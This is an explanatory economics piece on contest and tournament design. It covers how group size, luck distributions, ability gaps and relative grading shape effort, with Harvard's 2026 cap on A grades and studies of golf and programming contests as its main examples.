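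An organizer who knows the number of contestants could announce it. If the cost of effort e is e²/2, announcing it makes no difference to effort on average, because the extra effort in small contests exactly offsets the reduced effort in large ones. If the cost is e³/3, secrecy produces slightly more effort. In the example with two or ten contestants, average total effort is 2.51 when contestants don't know the number and 2.49 when they do. An organizer with other reasons to announce the number, such as fairness to entrants, would lose almost no effort by doing so.

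### Do people respond to the shape of luck?

In *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, List, Van Soest and colleagues (2014) tested the central prediction in a laboratory, where they could choose the distribution of luck. Their theory predicts that more contestants will raise individual effort if good luck is common and lower it if good luck is rare. According to Ryvkin and Drugov, the experiment used three distributions, with constant, rising and falling densities. Individual effort followed the predicted patterns.

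Total effort rose with the number of contestants under all three distributions. It rose even under the falling density because a density can fall while its hazard rate rises. If luck ranges from 0 to 10 and its density falls in a straight line to zero, a contestant's effort is 0.133 against one rival and 0.057 against nine, but total effort rises from 0.27 to 0.57. With more rivals, the leaders' luck tends to be closer to the top of the range, which leaves less room for the winner to be far ahead.

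List and colleagues also ran a field experiment on fishing. Researchers can't set the distribution of luck in fishing, so they combined biological and economic models to derive the theory's predictions. The test is more realistic but less strict, because a wrong prediction could come from the biology instead of the economics. The 2014 version found that the theory had "a fair amount of explanatory power" in both settings, and the published article, *On the role of group size in tournaments* (2020), found "substantial support" for it.

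The laboratory result is the more informative of the two about the mechanism, and it fits Song and Houser's finding that average effort hardly changed when they adjusted the prizes to the distribution of luck. Neither experiment used heavy-tailed luck, so the prediction that more contestants can reduce total effort still has only theoretical support. This is the prediction that matters most to anyone deciding whether to limit entry.

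Evidence from software contests is harder to compare with the model because the contestants differ in ability. Innovation Growth Lab's *submit trial* describes a study of 2,775 contestants in 755 contests to develop algorithms, with random assignment, and concludes that added rivalry is likely to raise performance. But Kevin Boudreau, Karim Lakhani and Michael Menietti, who carried out the study, reported in 2016 that most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals while the most skilled did better, a difference that a model of identical contestants can't explain.

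### Does a crowd weaken the will to compete?

In the economic model, a contestant cares about the number of rivals only because it affects her chance of winning. The psychologists Stephen Garcia and Avishalom Tor argued in 2009 that having more rivals weakens competitive motivation even when the chance of winning stays the same. They called this the N-effect and attributed it to social comparison, saying that people compare themselves closely with a few rivals but much less with an anonymous crowd.

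One of their studies found that average scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, were lower where more people took it at each venue. The other people at a venue are a tiny fraction of those competing for university places, so their number should hardly affect a student's incentive to do well. But crowded venues may be noisier or serve areas with weaker schools, and the correlation can't rule out either explanation.

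In an experiment by Garcia and Tor, participants took an easy quiz and tried to finish among the fastest 20%. Those who believed they were competing in a pool of 10 finished faster than those who believed they were in a pool of 100. The share of winners was the same in both pools so that people in the larger one would not have worse odds.

Kanchan Mukherjee and Robin Hogarth objected in 2010 that a person's chance of winning can change with the size of the group even if the same share of people win. Someone who is faster than 70% of people has about a 20% chance of finishing in the top two of a random group of 10, but only about a 1% chance of finishing in the top 20 of 100. Someone faster than 90% of people has a 77% chance in the small group and is almost certain to win in the large one. Both have good reason to hurry in the small group but less in the large one, where their speed relative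 to others already makes the result nearly certain.

The objection is serious for the quiz if participants had some idea of how fast they were. It explains less well why Garcia and Tor found a strong effect among people who often compare themselves with others and a weak one among people who don't. Social comparison may well affect effort, but the quiz doesn't show how much, because changing the group's size also changed what most participants could gain by hurrying.

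## How does class size matter when a fixed share gets the top grade?

If a fifth of students get an A, an average student's chance of getting one is 20% whether the class has ten students or 100. If there is only one prize and luck is normally distributed, a contestant in a field of 100 has less than a tenth of the incentive to work that she would have against a single rival. The incentive changes much less when the number of top grades grows with the class, as long as the students are equally able. If they differ in ability, theory predicts that a larger class will make the stronger students work harder and the weaker ones give up.

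### The cutoff in a large class

In a very large class, the distribution of luck among students is almost the same every time, so everyone can predict the lowest score that will earn the top grade. Suppose a share s of the class gets that grade, and let c be the amount of luck that a share s of students exceed, so that 1 − F(c) = s. If everyone else exerts effort e*, the cutoff score is e* + c.

A student who chooses an effort of e gets the grade if her luck is better than e* + c − e. One more unit of effort lowers the luck she needs by one unit, which raises her chance by the density of noise at that point. In a symmetric equilibrium e equals e*, so if the grade is worth W more than the next one down, each student works until

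C′(e) = W f(c)

Students raise their effort until its marginal disutility equals the value of the grade times the density of noise at the cutoff. With standard normal noise and a grade worth 1, this product is 0.40 if half the class gets the grade, 0.28 if a fifth does and 0.10 if a twentieth does. It falls because extra effort changes a student's grade only if she would otherwise have finished just below the cutoff, and far fewer students finish near the top of a class than near the middle. If the noise has a standard deviation of ten exam points, enough effort to add one point raises her chance of the grade by 4, 2.8 and 1 percentage points in the three cases.

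In a smaller class, the cutoff depends on how lucky a few classmates are. The gain from effort is then the density of noise averaged over the possible cutoffs. The table gives this gain for standard normal noise and a grade worth 1.

| Class size | Half get the grade | A fifth get it | One student gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.369 | 0.254 | 0.154 |
| 20 | 0.384 | 0.266 | 0.093 |
| 100 | 0.396 | 0.277 | 0.025 |
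| Very large | 0.399 | 0.280 | 0 |

When a fixed share of students gets the top grade, going from 10 students to 100 raises the incentive by 7% to 9%. But with uniform or exponential noise, class size makes no difference. With the heavy-tailed noise that made large single-prize contests discouraging, and half the class getting the grade, the incentive falls slightly as the class grows, from 0.27 with 10 students to 0.25 in a very large class.

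In a very large class, no student can move the cutoff by herself, so her incentive is the same as under a fixed standard set at e* + c. The two schemes differ when everyone changes effort together, because only the curve's cutoff moves with the class.

### When students differ in ability

In the calculation above, students are identical and only luck separates them. Andreoni and Brownback (2017), in *All pay auctions and group size*, instead assume that students differ in ability and that the student who works harder always gets the better grade. No student knows how able her classmates are, so she is unsure how much effort the top grade will take.

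They model the curve as an all-pay auction. Each student places a value v on the top grade, known only to her, and chooses how much effort to bid. A high value can also stand for high ability, because a student who finds studying easy has more to gain from competing.

Take two students and one top grade, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose effort rises with value according to some rule B(v). A student could bid as if her value were x instead of v. She would then beat any rival whose value is below x, which happens with probability x, and her expected payoff would be

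vx − B(x)

This is largest where v = B′(x). In equilibrium she has no reason to imitate anyone else, so x must equal v. The rule therefore satisfies B′(v) = v, and since a student with no interest in the grade bids nothing,

B(v) = v²/2

In larger classes, the chance x is replaced by Z(x), the probability that a student with value x gets the top grade, and the rule becomes B′(v) = v Z′(v). Effort rises with ability only where slightly more ability noticeably improves a student's chance. If half of a very large class gets the top grade, Z is close to zero for students below the median and close to one for those above it, so effort approaches a step function of ability, with nearly all the rise at the median.

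In the experiment, values ran up to $20. The table gives the predicted bids when half the bidders win.

| Value of winning | 2 bidders, 1 prize | 20 bidders, 10 prizes | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.63 | $0.04 | $0 |
| $8 | $1.60 | $1.28 | $0 |
| $12 | $3.60 | $7.55 | $10 |
| $15 | $5.63 | $9.86 | $10 |
| $20 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10 |
| Average over all values | $3.33 | $4.76 | $5.00 |

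In the very large group, everyone who values winning at more than $10 bids exactly $10. If they bid less, people just below the median could outbid them, and bidding more would cost more without improving their chances. People below the median bid nothing, because a winning bid would cost more than the prize is worth to them. In a pair, a weak bidder may meet someone even weaker, so a small bid is worth making. A strong bidder can bid less, because her only rival is probably weaker.

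### Bidding in pairs and in twenties

Andreoni and Brownback tested this with 60 students at the University of California, San Diego, in three sessions of 20. In each of 15 rounds, the computer gave each student a value between one cent and $20. Each student then made two bids, one against a single opponent for one prize and one against the other 19 for ten prizes. At the end, one auction chosen at random determined the payment.

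The model predicts 43% more bidding in the large auction, but the actual increase was 11.8%, about a quarter of that. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, since the large auction brought in more money in 34 of the 45 rounds.

According to the model, people with values below $8.48 should bid less in the large auction and everyone else should bid more. On average, subjects above that point bid about $1 more, while those below it bid only 8 cents less, which is not statistically significant. The abstract's claim that weaker types reduce their effort overstates this result. However, the predicted reduction was small, so the experiment had little chance of detecting it.

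The large auctions were also slightly better at ranking people by value. The person with the higher value bid more in about 79% of pairs in the large auctions and 77% in the small ones. The large auctions did better because they were better at separating people above the median from people below it. The small auctions were better at ranking people within the group below the median, as expected from the step, since in a large auction those people all have reason to bid close to nothing.

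Classroom grading usually has several cutoffs instead of one. Andreoni and Brownback expect a large class to work like several smaller contests, with strong students competing for an A and weaker ones for a B or C. Their experiment does not test this.

### Quizzes graded in tens and hundreds

Brownback (2018), in *A classroom experiment on effort allocation under relative grading*, tested the idea in an economics course of almost 600 students at the same university. The course had five pairs of online quizzes. For each student, the teacher graded one randomly chosen quiz from each pair within a group of 10 and the other within a group of 100. In both, the top 70% got three points and the others got one. Everyone had the same lectures and teacher, so only the size of the comparison group changed. The quizzes counted for about 13% of the course grade.

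A small group helps weak students and hurts strong ones. If the top 70% get the top grade, a student who is more able than 20% of the population has about a 26% chance of getting it in a random group of 10, but only about a 1% chance in a group of 100. For a student more able than 40% of the population, the chance is 77% in the small group and 98% in the large one. A student below the cutoff should therefore put more effort into a quiz graded in a small group, where she might meet weak classmates, while a student above it should put more into one graded in a large group, where her effort is more likely to earn her the top grade.

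Brownback measured effort by the time students spent on each quiz, which had a 30-minute limit. An earlier version of the study, *A Field Experiment on Effort Allocation under Relative Grading* (Brownback, 2014), reports that students spent 27 seconds longer on the large-group quiz, or about 3%. That comparison understates the effect, because students spent less time on whichever quiz they took first, and they more often took the large-group quiz first. Correcting for the order raises the difference to 46 seconds, or about 5%.

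Students below the cutoff spent an average of 44 seconds longer on the large-group quiz, although the model predicted they would spend less time on it. Only about the weakest 2% clearly spent less time, and that group of about a dozen students is too small to show how weak students in general respond.

One explanation is that students misjudged their classmates. Weak students tend to avoid advanced economics courses, so this class was stronger than the students' earlier classes. A student with a grade average of 2.24 would have been at about the 30th percentile in a typical introductory course but was at about the 10th here. If she didn't allow for this, she would have thought she was close to the cutoff and that the large-group quiz was worth the effort. Brownback calculates that this mistake would account for much, but not all, of the gap between the model and the data. General overconfidence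 would have a similar effect, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The extra time had no detectable effect on quiz scores. Each quiz had only four questions, so a small improvement would have been hard to see, but the result is still a reason not to equate time spent with learning. Together, the two experiments suggest that larger comparison groups raise effort slightly and discourage weak students less than the theory predicts.

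Real comparison groups vary far more in size than these. Brownback notes that one Texas high school covered by the state's top-tenth admission rule had 6,015 students and another had nine.

### Harvard's cap on A grades

In May 2026, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted 458 to 201 to limit A grades in undergraduate courses from autumn 2027. A's made up 60% of undergraduate letter grades in 2025, up from 24% in 2005, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. Under the new rule, a teacher may give A's to at most 20% of the undergraduates taking a course for a letter grade, plus four more students. A class of 5 can have 5 A's, a class of 10 can have 6, and a class of 100 can have 24.

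The rule caps the number of A's but doesn't impose a full curve, because teachers may give fewer A's than it allows and as many A-minuses as they like. *A proposal for updating grading policies*, by Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading, justifies this by distinguishing mastery from distinction. All students can master a subject, so every grade up to A-minus rests on an absolute standard. An A is for "extraordinary distinction", which the committee takes to mean standing out from other students.

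In a class of N students, at most 0.2N + 4 can get an A. The cap therefore has no effect in classes of five or fewer, where everyone can get an A. The committee added the four because a plain 20% limit might leave a tiny class with no A's, and because small courses often attract advanced and highly motivated students.

The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz thought the cap's allowance of four extra A's per class was too generous. *An Improved Grade Cap Amendment* (Schwartz, 2026) uses 2024–25 enrolments to compare the share of A's teachers gave with the share they could give under the cap. In classes of 12 or fewer, the share would fall only from 77% to 71%, while in larger classes it would fall from 61% to 27%. Small classes make up more than half of Harvard's courses but only 13% of enrolments, so the cap would barely change grading in many courses but still affect most students' grades.

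Schwartz proposed capping the number of A's in a class of N students at 0.2N + 0.6√N, rounded up. If students in the top fifth of the college were assigned to classes at random, a class would have 0.2N of them on average. The second term allows for classes that have more, and is large enough to cover about 95% of cases. The cap would permit three A's in a class of five and four in a class of ten. The chance that five students picked at random all belong to the top fifth is about 1 in 3,000.

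But students don't end up in seminars at random. The committee's case for the extra A's depends on small classes having better students. Schwartz replies that an A in an advanced course should mean standing out among advanced students. The two proposals allow nearly the same share of A's overall, 32% and 31%, so the disagreement is about which students should have to compete. The faculty adopted the committee's formula.

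### Where would students compete hardest?

Schwartz's prediction of fierce competition in large classes and none in small ones is right for classes of five or fewer, but the formula for the gain from effort gives a different result for somewhat larger ones. The table assumes equally able students, normally distributed luck with a standard deviation of ten exam points, and a teacher who gives as many As as the cap allows. The last two columns show how many percentage points a student's chance of an A changes when she gains one exam point and when she helps one classmate gain one.

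| Class size | A's allowed | Share of class | She gains a point | One classmate gains a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 60% | +3.6 | −0.40 |
| 20 | 8 | 40% | +3.7 | −0.20 |
| 100 | 24 | 24% | +3.1 | −0.03 |

In this calculation, effort matters most in classes of about 10 to 20, because the cutoff falls near the middle of the class, where scores are closest together. These classes would also give students the strongest reason not to help each other. Helping one classmate hurts a student's own chances about 13 times as much in a class of ten as in a lecture of 100.

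This supports the argument of Richard Thomas, a Harvard classicist who opposed the cap. He told Harvard Magazine that a class of 20 or fewer should involve collaborative learning, and that an imposed distribution would "likely breed cut-throat competition". The strength of the effect would depend on how many A's the teacher would otherwise give. In a class of ten, a cap of six A's has no effect if she would have given only five anyway.

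Even in a seminar, students might still cooperate. Suppose two students in a class of ten help each other, and each gains a point. Each one's chance of an A rises by about 3.2 percentage points, because her own improvement helps her much more than her friend's hurts her. The other eight students' chances fall. If all ten work together and gain a point each, nobody's chance changes, although all of them may have learned more. The cap gives students a reason to choose whom they help, and a student with no study partners would be worse off.

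### Ranking students for honours

The faculty also voted, by 498 to 157, to award honours and prizes by average percentile rank instead of grade point average. According to Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*, the ranking will not appear on transcripts. In a class of n students, the one who ranks r-th from the bottom gets

(r − 1)/(n − 1)

Students with the same grade each get the average of their ranks. The university then averages each student's results over all her letter-graded courses. Teachers may submit numerical scores with the grades, which would break most of the ties.

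The cap makes small classes attractive because an A is easier to get in them. The committee argues that percentile rank offsets this for students who dislike risk. Suppose a teacher gives as many A's as the cap allows, gives everyone else an A-minus, and submits only letter grades. The A-minus students then have a percentile rank of about 38% in a class of 100, but only 17% in a class of ten. The A students have a rank of 88% in the large class and 72% in the small one. If everyone in a seminar of five gets an A, they all have a rank of 50%, so the easy A improves a student's transcript but does little to help her earn honours.

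Percentile ranks average 50% in any class, so a student who is as able as her classmates can expect the same rank on average in a small class as in a large one, but her rank will be less predictable in the small class. If classmates were a random sample, the rank of a middling student would typically vary by about 17 percentage points in a class of ten and by 5 in a class of 100. Much of this variation would average out over a whole degree. The ranking therefore removes the advantage of easy A's in the competition for honours, but a student who cares mainly about what employers see still has good reason to look for small classes.

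Percentile rank could affect competition more than the cap does. Under the cap, a student who is sure of an A, or has no hope of one, loses nothing by helping a classmate. If teachers submit scores, overtaking any classmate improves a student's percentile rank, whether she is near the top or the bottom. Her expected rank equals her chance of beating a random classmate. With equally able students, one extra exam point raises her expected rank by about 2.8 percentage points in a class of any size, including a seminar of five where everyone gets an A.

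Many students care much less about honours than about the grades on their transcripts, so the incentive may be weak in practice. A course can avoid both schemes by grading its students only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The faculty rejected, by 364 votes to 292, an extra "satisfactory-plus" grade for courses that do this. CBS News' *Harvard will cap number of A grades awarded* incorrectly states that they rejected a way to opt out.

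### The argument about competition

In a February 2026 survey of students, 85% of respondents opposed the cap. The committee replied that competition is inevitable wherever distinctions matter. It argued that when most grades are A's, students compete through activities outside the classroom instead, and worry that a single A-minus will cost them honours. The committee also suggested that teachers design assignments that reward collaboration.

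A shorter document for the faculty debate, Harvard's *"A Proposal for Updating Grading Policies" Key Points for Deliberation*, adds that few students believe they would sabotage a classmate for an A. This is not very reassuring, because people may not know or admit what they would do, and sabotage is the extreme case. Keeping one's notes to oneself takes much less ill will. Stephanie Burt, an English professor who voted for the cap, accepted that it would discourage collaboration in some courses that rely on group work, but told Harvard Magazine that this was "a price worth paying" for grades that employers can understand.

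*Fewer A's Shouldn't Mean Fewer Friends* (Yu, 2026), published in Harvard's student newspaper, *The Harvard Crimson*, describes fears that pre-medical students will feed each other wrong answers. Yu replies that many problem sets are nearly impossible to do alone, so even competitive students will have to work together. The calculation for two study partners also favors working together, but this doesn't help students whom nobody chooses as a partner.

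Tobin (2026), in *Worried About the Grade Cap?*, advises classmates to study more. This is good advice for one student, but if everyone in a large class follows it, the number of A's stays the same.

The Harvard Crimson's editorial board raises a different objection in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), that relative grading makes little sense in courses such as Mathematics 55, which only exceptionally well-prepared students take. A student who would easily get an A in an ordinary course may miss one there, so the cap could discourage her from enrolling. The committee had foreseen this problem and recommended letting an easier course transfer some of its A's to a more demanding one on a similar subject.

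### Since the vote

The cap has already begun to affect grading. Amanda Claybaugh, the dean of undergraduate education, urged teachers to treat it as an "absolute maximum" from autumn 2026, and those running several large introductory courses agreed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to 'Nudge'* (2026). In theatre, dance and media courses, where 91% of undergraduates got an A the previous year, some teachers have introduced detailed marking schemes. One teacher now gives more weight to written work and punctuality, and worries about having to give the most creative student a B. Federico Cortese, who conducts a student orchestra of more than 100, would accept pass/fail grading if all performance courses used it.

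Marks that are easy to defend, such as those for punctuality, may also be easy to earn without doing the work that matters most. If students respond by concentrating on punctuality, a stronger incentive could make their acting worse.

Teachers in other subjects need harder tests. In *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, Rinard (2026) describes plans for written exams and a three-hour final in a course on happiness. If a test is so easy that most students score above 95%, a careless slip can decide who gets an A. The committee advises that a student who averages 97% should not end up with an A-minus, so it wants courses to be hard enough to spread out students' scores.

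The idea of capping A grades may be spreading. Yale was debating a cap in November 2026, and The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026) reported the same fears about competition but argued that some competition is healthy.

Harvard will review its policy after three years. A simple comparison of effort before and after the cap would be misleading, because students were already working more. The Harvard Crimson's *More Work, Fewer Screens* (2026) analysed about 130,000 course evaluations and found that reported time on coursework rose between autumn 2023 and spring 2026. In one course once known for being easy, it rose from about two hours a week to nearly four.

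Comparing classes of different sizes would be more informative. The cap cuts the share of A's by more than half in classes of more than 12 students and hardly at all in smaller ones. If it makes students work harder, hours should therefore rise more in larger classes. The comparison would still be imperfect, because students may move to small classes to avoid the cap, and percentile ranking starts at the same time in classes of every size.

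## What happens to effort when contestants differ in ability?

Classmates and colleagues usually differ in ability. When two people compete and one has a clear advantage, both have less reason to work hard, because extra effort by either is less likely to change who wins.

Suppose two contestants have the same cost of effort, but one starts with a lead of h, as if she had already produced h units before the contest began. She wins with probability G(eᵢ − eⱼ + h). Both contestants end up with the same condition:

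C′(e) = (W1 − W2) g(h)

The density g(h) replaces the tie density g(0). If each contestant's noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, g(h) equals g(0) times exp(−h²/4). The table uses the earlier example, with a prize spread of 3.54 and an effort cost of e²/2.

| Head start | Favourite's chance of winning | Effort of each contestant | Fall in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | – |
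| 1 | 76% | 0.78 | 22% |
| 2 | 92% | 0.37 | 63% |
| 3 | 98% | 0.11 | 89% |

When one contestant is stronger, both reduce their effort by the same amount. A little extra effort changes the result only if the two would otherwise have finished almost level, and the chance of that is the same for both. If the favourite has a head start of 2, they finish almost level only when the underdog's luck is better by about 2. Raising effort by 0.1 then adds one percentage point to either contestant's chance of winning, compared with nearly three in an even contest.

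A head start can't increase effort as long as both contestants draw their luck from the same distribution, normal or not, because g then has its maximum at zero. The lottery contest gives a similar result. If each of the favourite's tickets counts k times, each contestant spends k/(1 + k)² of the value of the prize, which is 25% when k is 1, 22% when it is 2 and 16% when it is 4.

An employer can offset the effect of a small ability gap on effort with a larger prize spread. At a head start of 1, a spread 28% larger restores effort to 1. At a head start of 2, the spread would have to be 2.7 times as large, and the equilibrium would no longer hold, because the underdog could do better against a favourite who chooses 1 by raising her own effort from 1 to about 2.6. This would increase her chance of winning from 8% to 39%.

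### Why weaker workers want to join the stronger league

Lazear and Rosen treat ability as a lower cost of effort instead of a head start. Suppose effort costs able workers e²/4 and less able workers e²/2, and each unit of output is worth 1. Efficient effort is then 2 for the able and 1 for the less able. If the two groups compete in separate leagues, each league needs a gap of 3.54 between the winning and losing prizes to induce it. The prizes are 3.77 and 0.23 in the strong league, and 2.77 and −0.77 in the weak one.

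A less able worker can expect 0.50 in her own league, after subtracting the cost of her effort. If she joined the strong league, her optimal effort would be about 0.6 and she would win only 16% of the time, but she could expect 0.62 because both prizes are higher by 1.

A less able contestant can't lose by moving up to the strong league, however large the gap in ability. Each unit by which her rivals outwork her lowers her expected winnings by at most the prize spread times g(0), which equals V, the value of a unit of output. But each unit also raises both prizes in the strong league by V. If firms don't know who is able, everyone applies to the strong league, which then loses money because its prizes are set for contestants who each produce 2.

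Pairing workers at random doesn't solve the problem, because the larger ability group is evenly matched more often and therefore has a stronger incentive. One prize spread suits both groups only when they are equally large. If 80% of workers are able, for example, a spread that gives them the right incentive to choose an effort of 2 gives the less able 14% too little incentive to choose 1.

The strong league could keep out less able contestants by making its prize spread so large that they would not risk losing there, but its own members would then work too hard, much as in a rat race. Lazear and Rosen think this is why firms look at credentials and past performance before letting people compete. They also mention tryouts and minor leagues, which help workers find out how able they are. A piece rate avoids the difficulty because each person then chooses her own efficient effort.

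### How large should a handicap be?

If everyone knows which workers are more able, a firm can let the two groups compete and give the weaker worker a handicap in the form of extra units added to her output before the two are compared. The table continues the example, with the spread in every row set so that the stronger worker chooses 2 and the weaker one chooses 1.

| Handicap | Spread | Stronger worker wins | Her average prize | Weaker worker's average prize |
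|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.55 | 76% | 2.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 3.77 | 64% | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 3.54 | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |

A full handicap makes the contest even and needs the smallest spread. But the stronger worker would leave, because she would get only 1.50 on average and could get 2 by competing against people like herself. With no handicap, the weaker worker would leave. Lazear and Rosen show that when the gap is small, both are willing to take part if the handicap is half the gap. The stronger worker keeps an advantage because she contributes more to output.

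A firm could instead drop the handicap and pay the weaker worker more for the same result. In the first row, adding 0.68 to both of her prizes and taking 0.68 from both of the stronger worker's would give each worker the same average pay as in her own league. Lazear and Rosen call it surprising that favouring the less able this way can be efficient.

Some experimental evidence supports handicaps. Schotter and Weigelt (1992), as cited in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015), found that effort rose when they reduced differences in subjects' costs, as an affirmative action policy might. However, disadvantaged students in Bull and colleagues' experiment worked harder than the theory predicted, so the loss from leaving a contest uneven may be smaller than the formula implies. Handicaps based on past results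 also let people earn a better handicap by doing badly now, a problem the one-period model leaves out.

### Did Tiger Woods make other golfers worse?

The best-known evidence on uneven contests comes from men's golf, which Tiger Woods dominated in the early 2000s. The economist Jennifer Brown used PGA tournaments from 1999 to 2006 to compare how the same golfer scored on the same course with and without Woods in the field. Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009), which describes an early version of the study, reports that other golfers scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round when Woods played, and 0.8 worse over four rounds. The effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump. *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011) reports Brown's published calculation that the others' weaker play accounted for about $6 million of the $54.5 million Woods earned over the period.

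Woods tended to enter the harder tournaments, so simply comparing scores with and without him would be misleading. In the data used in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, 2017), top-ranked golfers scored 6.0 strokes worse in tournaments that Woods entered. Brown's published estimate for these golfers is 1.4 strokes, so the adjustments for courses, weather and other factors have to remove more than three-quarters of the raw difference. A modest error in those adjustments would change the estimate substantially.

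Brown argued that harder courses couldn't explain the result, because they would also have hurt weaker players, whose scores hardly changed in the early version of the paper. In the published estimates, however, golfers ranked below the top 20 but within about the top 200 also did 0.8 strokes worse over four rounds, which weakens the argument.

Nerves could also explain the superstar effect. Several professionals told Brown that golfers might be trying too hard rather than too little. But Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo found in 2009 that golfers placed in Woods's group by the tour's partly random draw did no worse than others. Babington and colleagues think this casts doubt on the superstar effect itself, but it is better evidence against nerves, because golfers in the other groups were also competing with Woods for the same prize money.

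The more serious objection is statistical. Connolly and Rendleman argued in a 2014 comment that Brown's result weakens when the sample includes tournaments she left out. They also pointed out that golfers in the same tournament share conditions that no one records, such as the positions of the holes, so, as in Ehrenberg and Bognanno's study, thousands of scores may contain much less information than they seem to.

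Babington and colleagues repeated the analysis with both criticisms in mind. In the first round, top-ranked golfers took 0.68 more strokes when Woods played, with a standard error of 0.35, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Over the whole tournament they took 1.1 more strokes, but the standard error was about 1.0, so the true effect could be anything from one stroke fewer to three more. These estimates are close to Brown's but much less certain.

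Babington and colleagues also studied other dominant athletes: Annika Sörenstam in women's golf, and Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn in alpine skiing. They found no clear effect on top-ranked rivals and concluded that competing against superior talent doesn't discourage professional athletes. Their estimates are too imprecise to support that conclusion. In women's golf, the estimate for a whole tournament was an improvement of 0.6 strokes, with a standard error of 0.9, and the estimates for skiing times were even less precise.

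They did find that the lowest-ranked men were about eight percentage points more likely to finish a downhill race when Maier took part, and they suggest that weaker skiers may learn from a star. But those skiers' estimated times were, if anything, slower. Perhaps they were skiing more cautiously, as someone with no hope of winning might.

Woods probably made the leading golfers play slightly worse, at least in the first round, but the size of the effect is very uncertain and nobody has shown that it is common in other sports. All of this evidence concerns underdogs. There is less evidence on favourites, though Boudreau and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Casas-Arce and Martínez-Jerez of a contest over several periods, in which leaders eased off as their lead grew.

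### Programmers with more rivals

Boudreau and colleagues studied software contests that allow a cleaner test, because the organizer, TopCoder, randomly assigned programmers to groups of different sizes. The contests ran weekly between 2005 and 2007, and programmers of known skill competed for cash by solving algorithmic problems.

Boudreau and colleagues use the same kind of all-pay auction as Andreoni and Brownback. With one prize, n contestants and abilities v spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule B′(v) = v Z′(v) gives

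B(v) = ((n − 1)/n) vⁿ

When the field grows from two contestants to five, someone with an ability of 0.1 cuts her effort from 0.005 to almost nothing, which is a negligible change. At an ability of 0.6, effort falls from 0.18 to 0.06, because she had a fair chance of beating one rival but is unlikely to beat four. At an ability of 1, effort rises from 0.50 to 0.80. The most able contestant is still the favourite, but the best of four rivals will probably be closer to her in ability than a single rival would be.

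The results followed this pattern, including the weak response of the least skilled programmers. The study measured scores rather than hours of work, but random assignment makes it hard to attribute the pattern to anything but the number of rivals. A larger field therefore seems to widen the gap between the best contestants and the rest, which suits a sponsor who needs one excellent solution but not an employer who needs everyone to do well.

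### Strong classmates and lower grades

Less able workers want to join Lazear and Rosen's strong league because its prizes are higher. At school, the prizes are often the same however strong the competition is. If a university gives an A the same weight whichever class it comes from, a student graded on a curve is better off among weaker classmates.

Stronger classmates can greatly reduce a student's chance of a top grade. Suppose the top fifth of a big class gets an A, and scores are normally distributed. An average student has a 20% chance of an A. If her classmates' average score rises by half a standard deviation while she performs as before, her chance falls to 9%.

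Teachers may grade students relative to their classmates even without an official curve. Caterina Calsamiglia and Annalisa Loviglio compared teachers' grades with results on externally marked tests in state schools in Catalonia. They reported in 2019 that a student with better classmates got lower grades from her teachers than her test results would predict. Such grades can decide which courses a student may take later, so good classmates can limit her options even if she learns more from them.

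The study is about grades, so it doesn't show whether students with strong classmates work less. The head-start formula suggests that stronger classmates would discourage a student who was already below the cutoff for an A, but might make one who had been comfortably above it work harder.

### Sorting people into divisions

The simplest remedy for an uneven contest is to match people of similar ability. Suppose contestants' head starts are spread evenly over four standard deviations of noise, and the organizer pairs contestants at random. With the same prize spread, average effort is 64% of what it would be if every contest were even. Splitting the field into two divisions by ability raises this to 86%, and splitting it into four raises it to 96%.

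When contestants are divided by skill, the people just above a boundary are the weakest in their division. *Motives, Gender, and Experience*, a more recent study of Topcoder, measures the effect of facing better opponents by comparing programmers on either side of the boundary between skill divisions. It covers 1,677 people in 38 matches. Those who faced stronger opponents performed 20% worse on average, and the drop was larger for women and for more experienced programmers. Experience may make people better at judging when they are going to lose.

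Prizes also affect which division contestants want to compete in. If the top division pays much more, weaker contestants will try to get into it, as in Lazear and Rosen's model. If every division pays the same, strong contestants have a reason to hide their ability and stay in a lower one.

### Shortlisting the best two

An organizer can also admit only the strongest entrants. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Everyone Can Submit*, study this as a way for online contest platforms to cope with the surge in entries since AI writing and coding tools arrived. The organizer ranks everyone who registers by ability, admits the best few and announces the ability of the best person rejected. Luck plays no part in the contest between the finalists. Each unit of performance takes a given contestant the same amount of effort, and more able contestants need less effort per unit.

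In the model, an organizer who wants the best single performance from a very large field does best with two finalists and one prize. The top performance is then a third better than if everyone competes. This is because finalists from such a large field are almost equally able, so they behave like bidders in the all-pay auction described earlier. With that example's $100 prize, the higher of the two finalists' efforts averages 67. With ten finalists, total effort still averages 100, but it is spread over more people, and the highest effort averages only 53. With no shortlist, the highest effort averages close to 50.

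Total performance is the same for any number of finalists, so for an organizer who cares about the total, the only benefit of a shortlist is having fewer entries to judge. In small fields, a longer shortlist produces a better winner for some distributions of ability.

Some of the same researchers made much bolder claims in an earlier paper, *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). In its model, finalists learn only that they have qualified, not where the cut-off was. Admitting two finalists again maximizes the highest individual effort. To maximize total effort, the organizer admits at most about 32% of a large field and gives equal prizes to all but one finalist. Total effort then grows in proportion to the number of people who register, even though the prize money stays the same.

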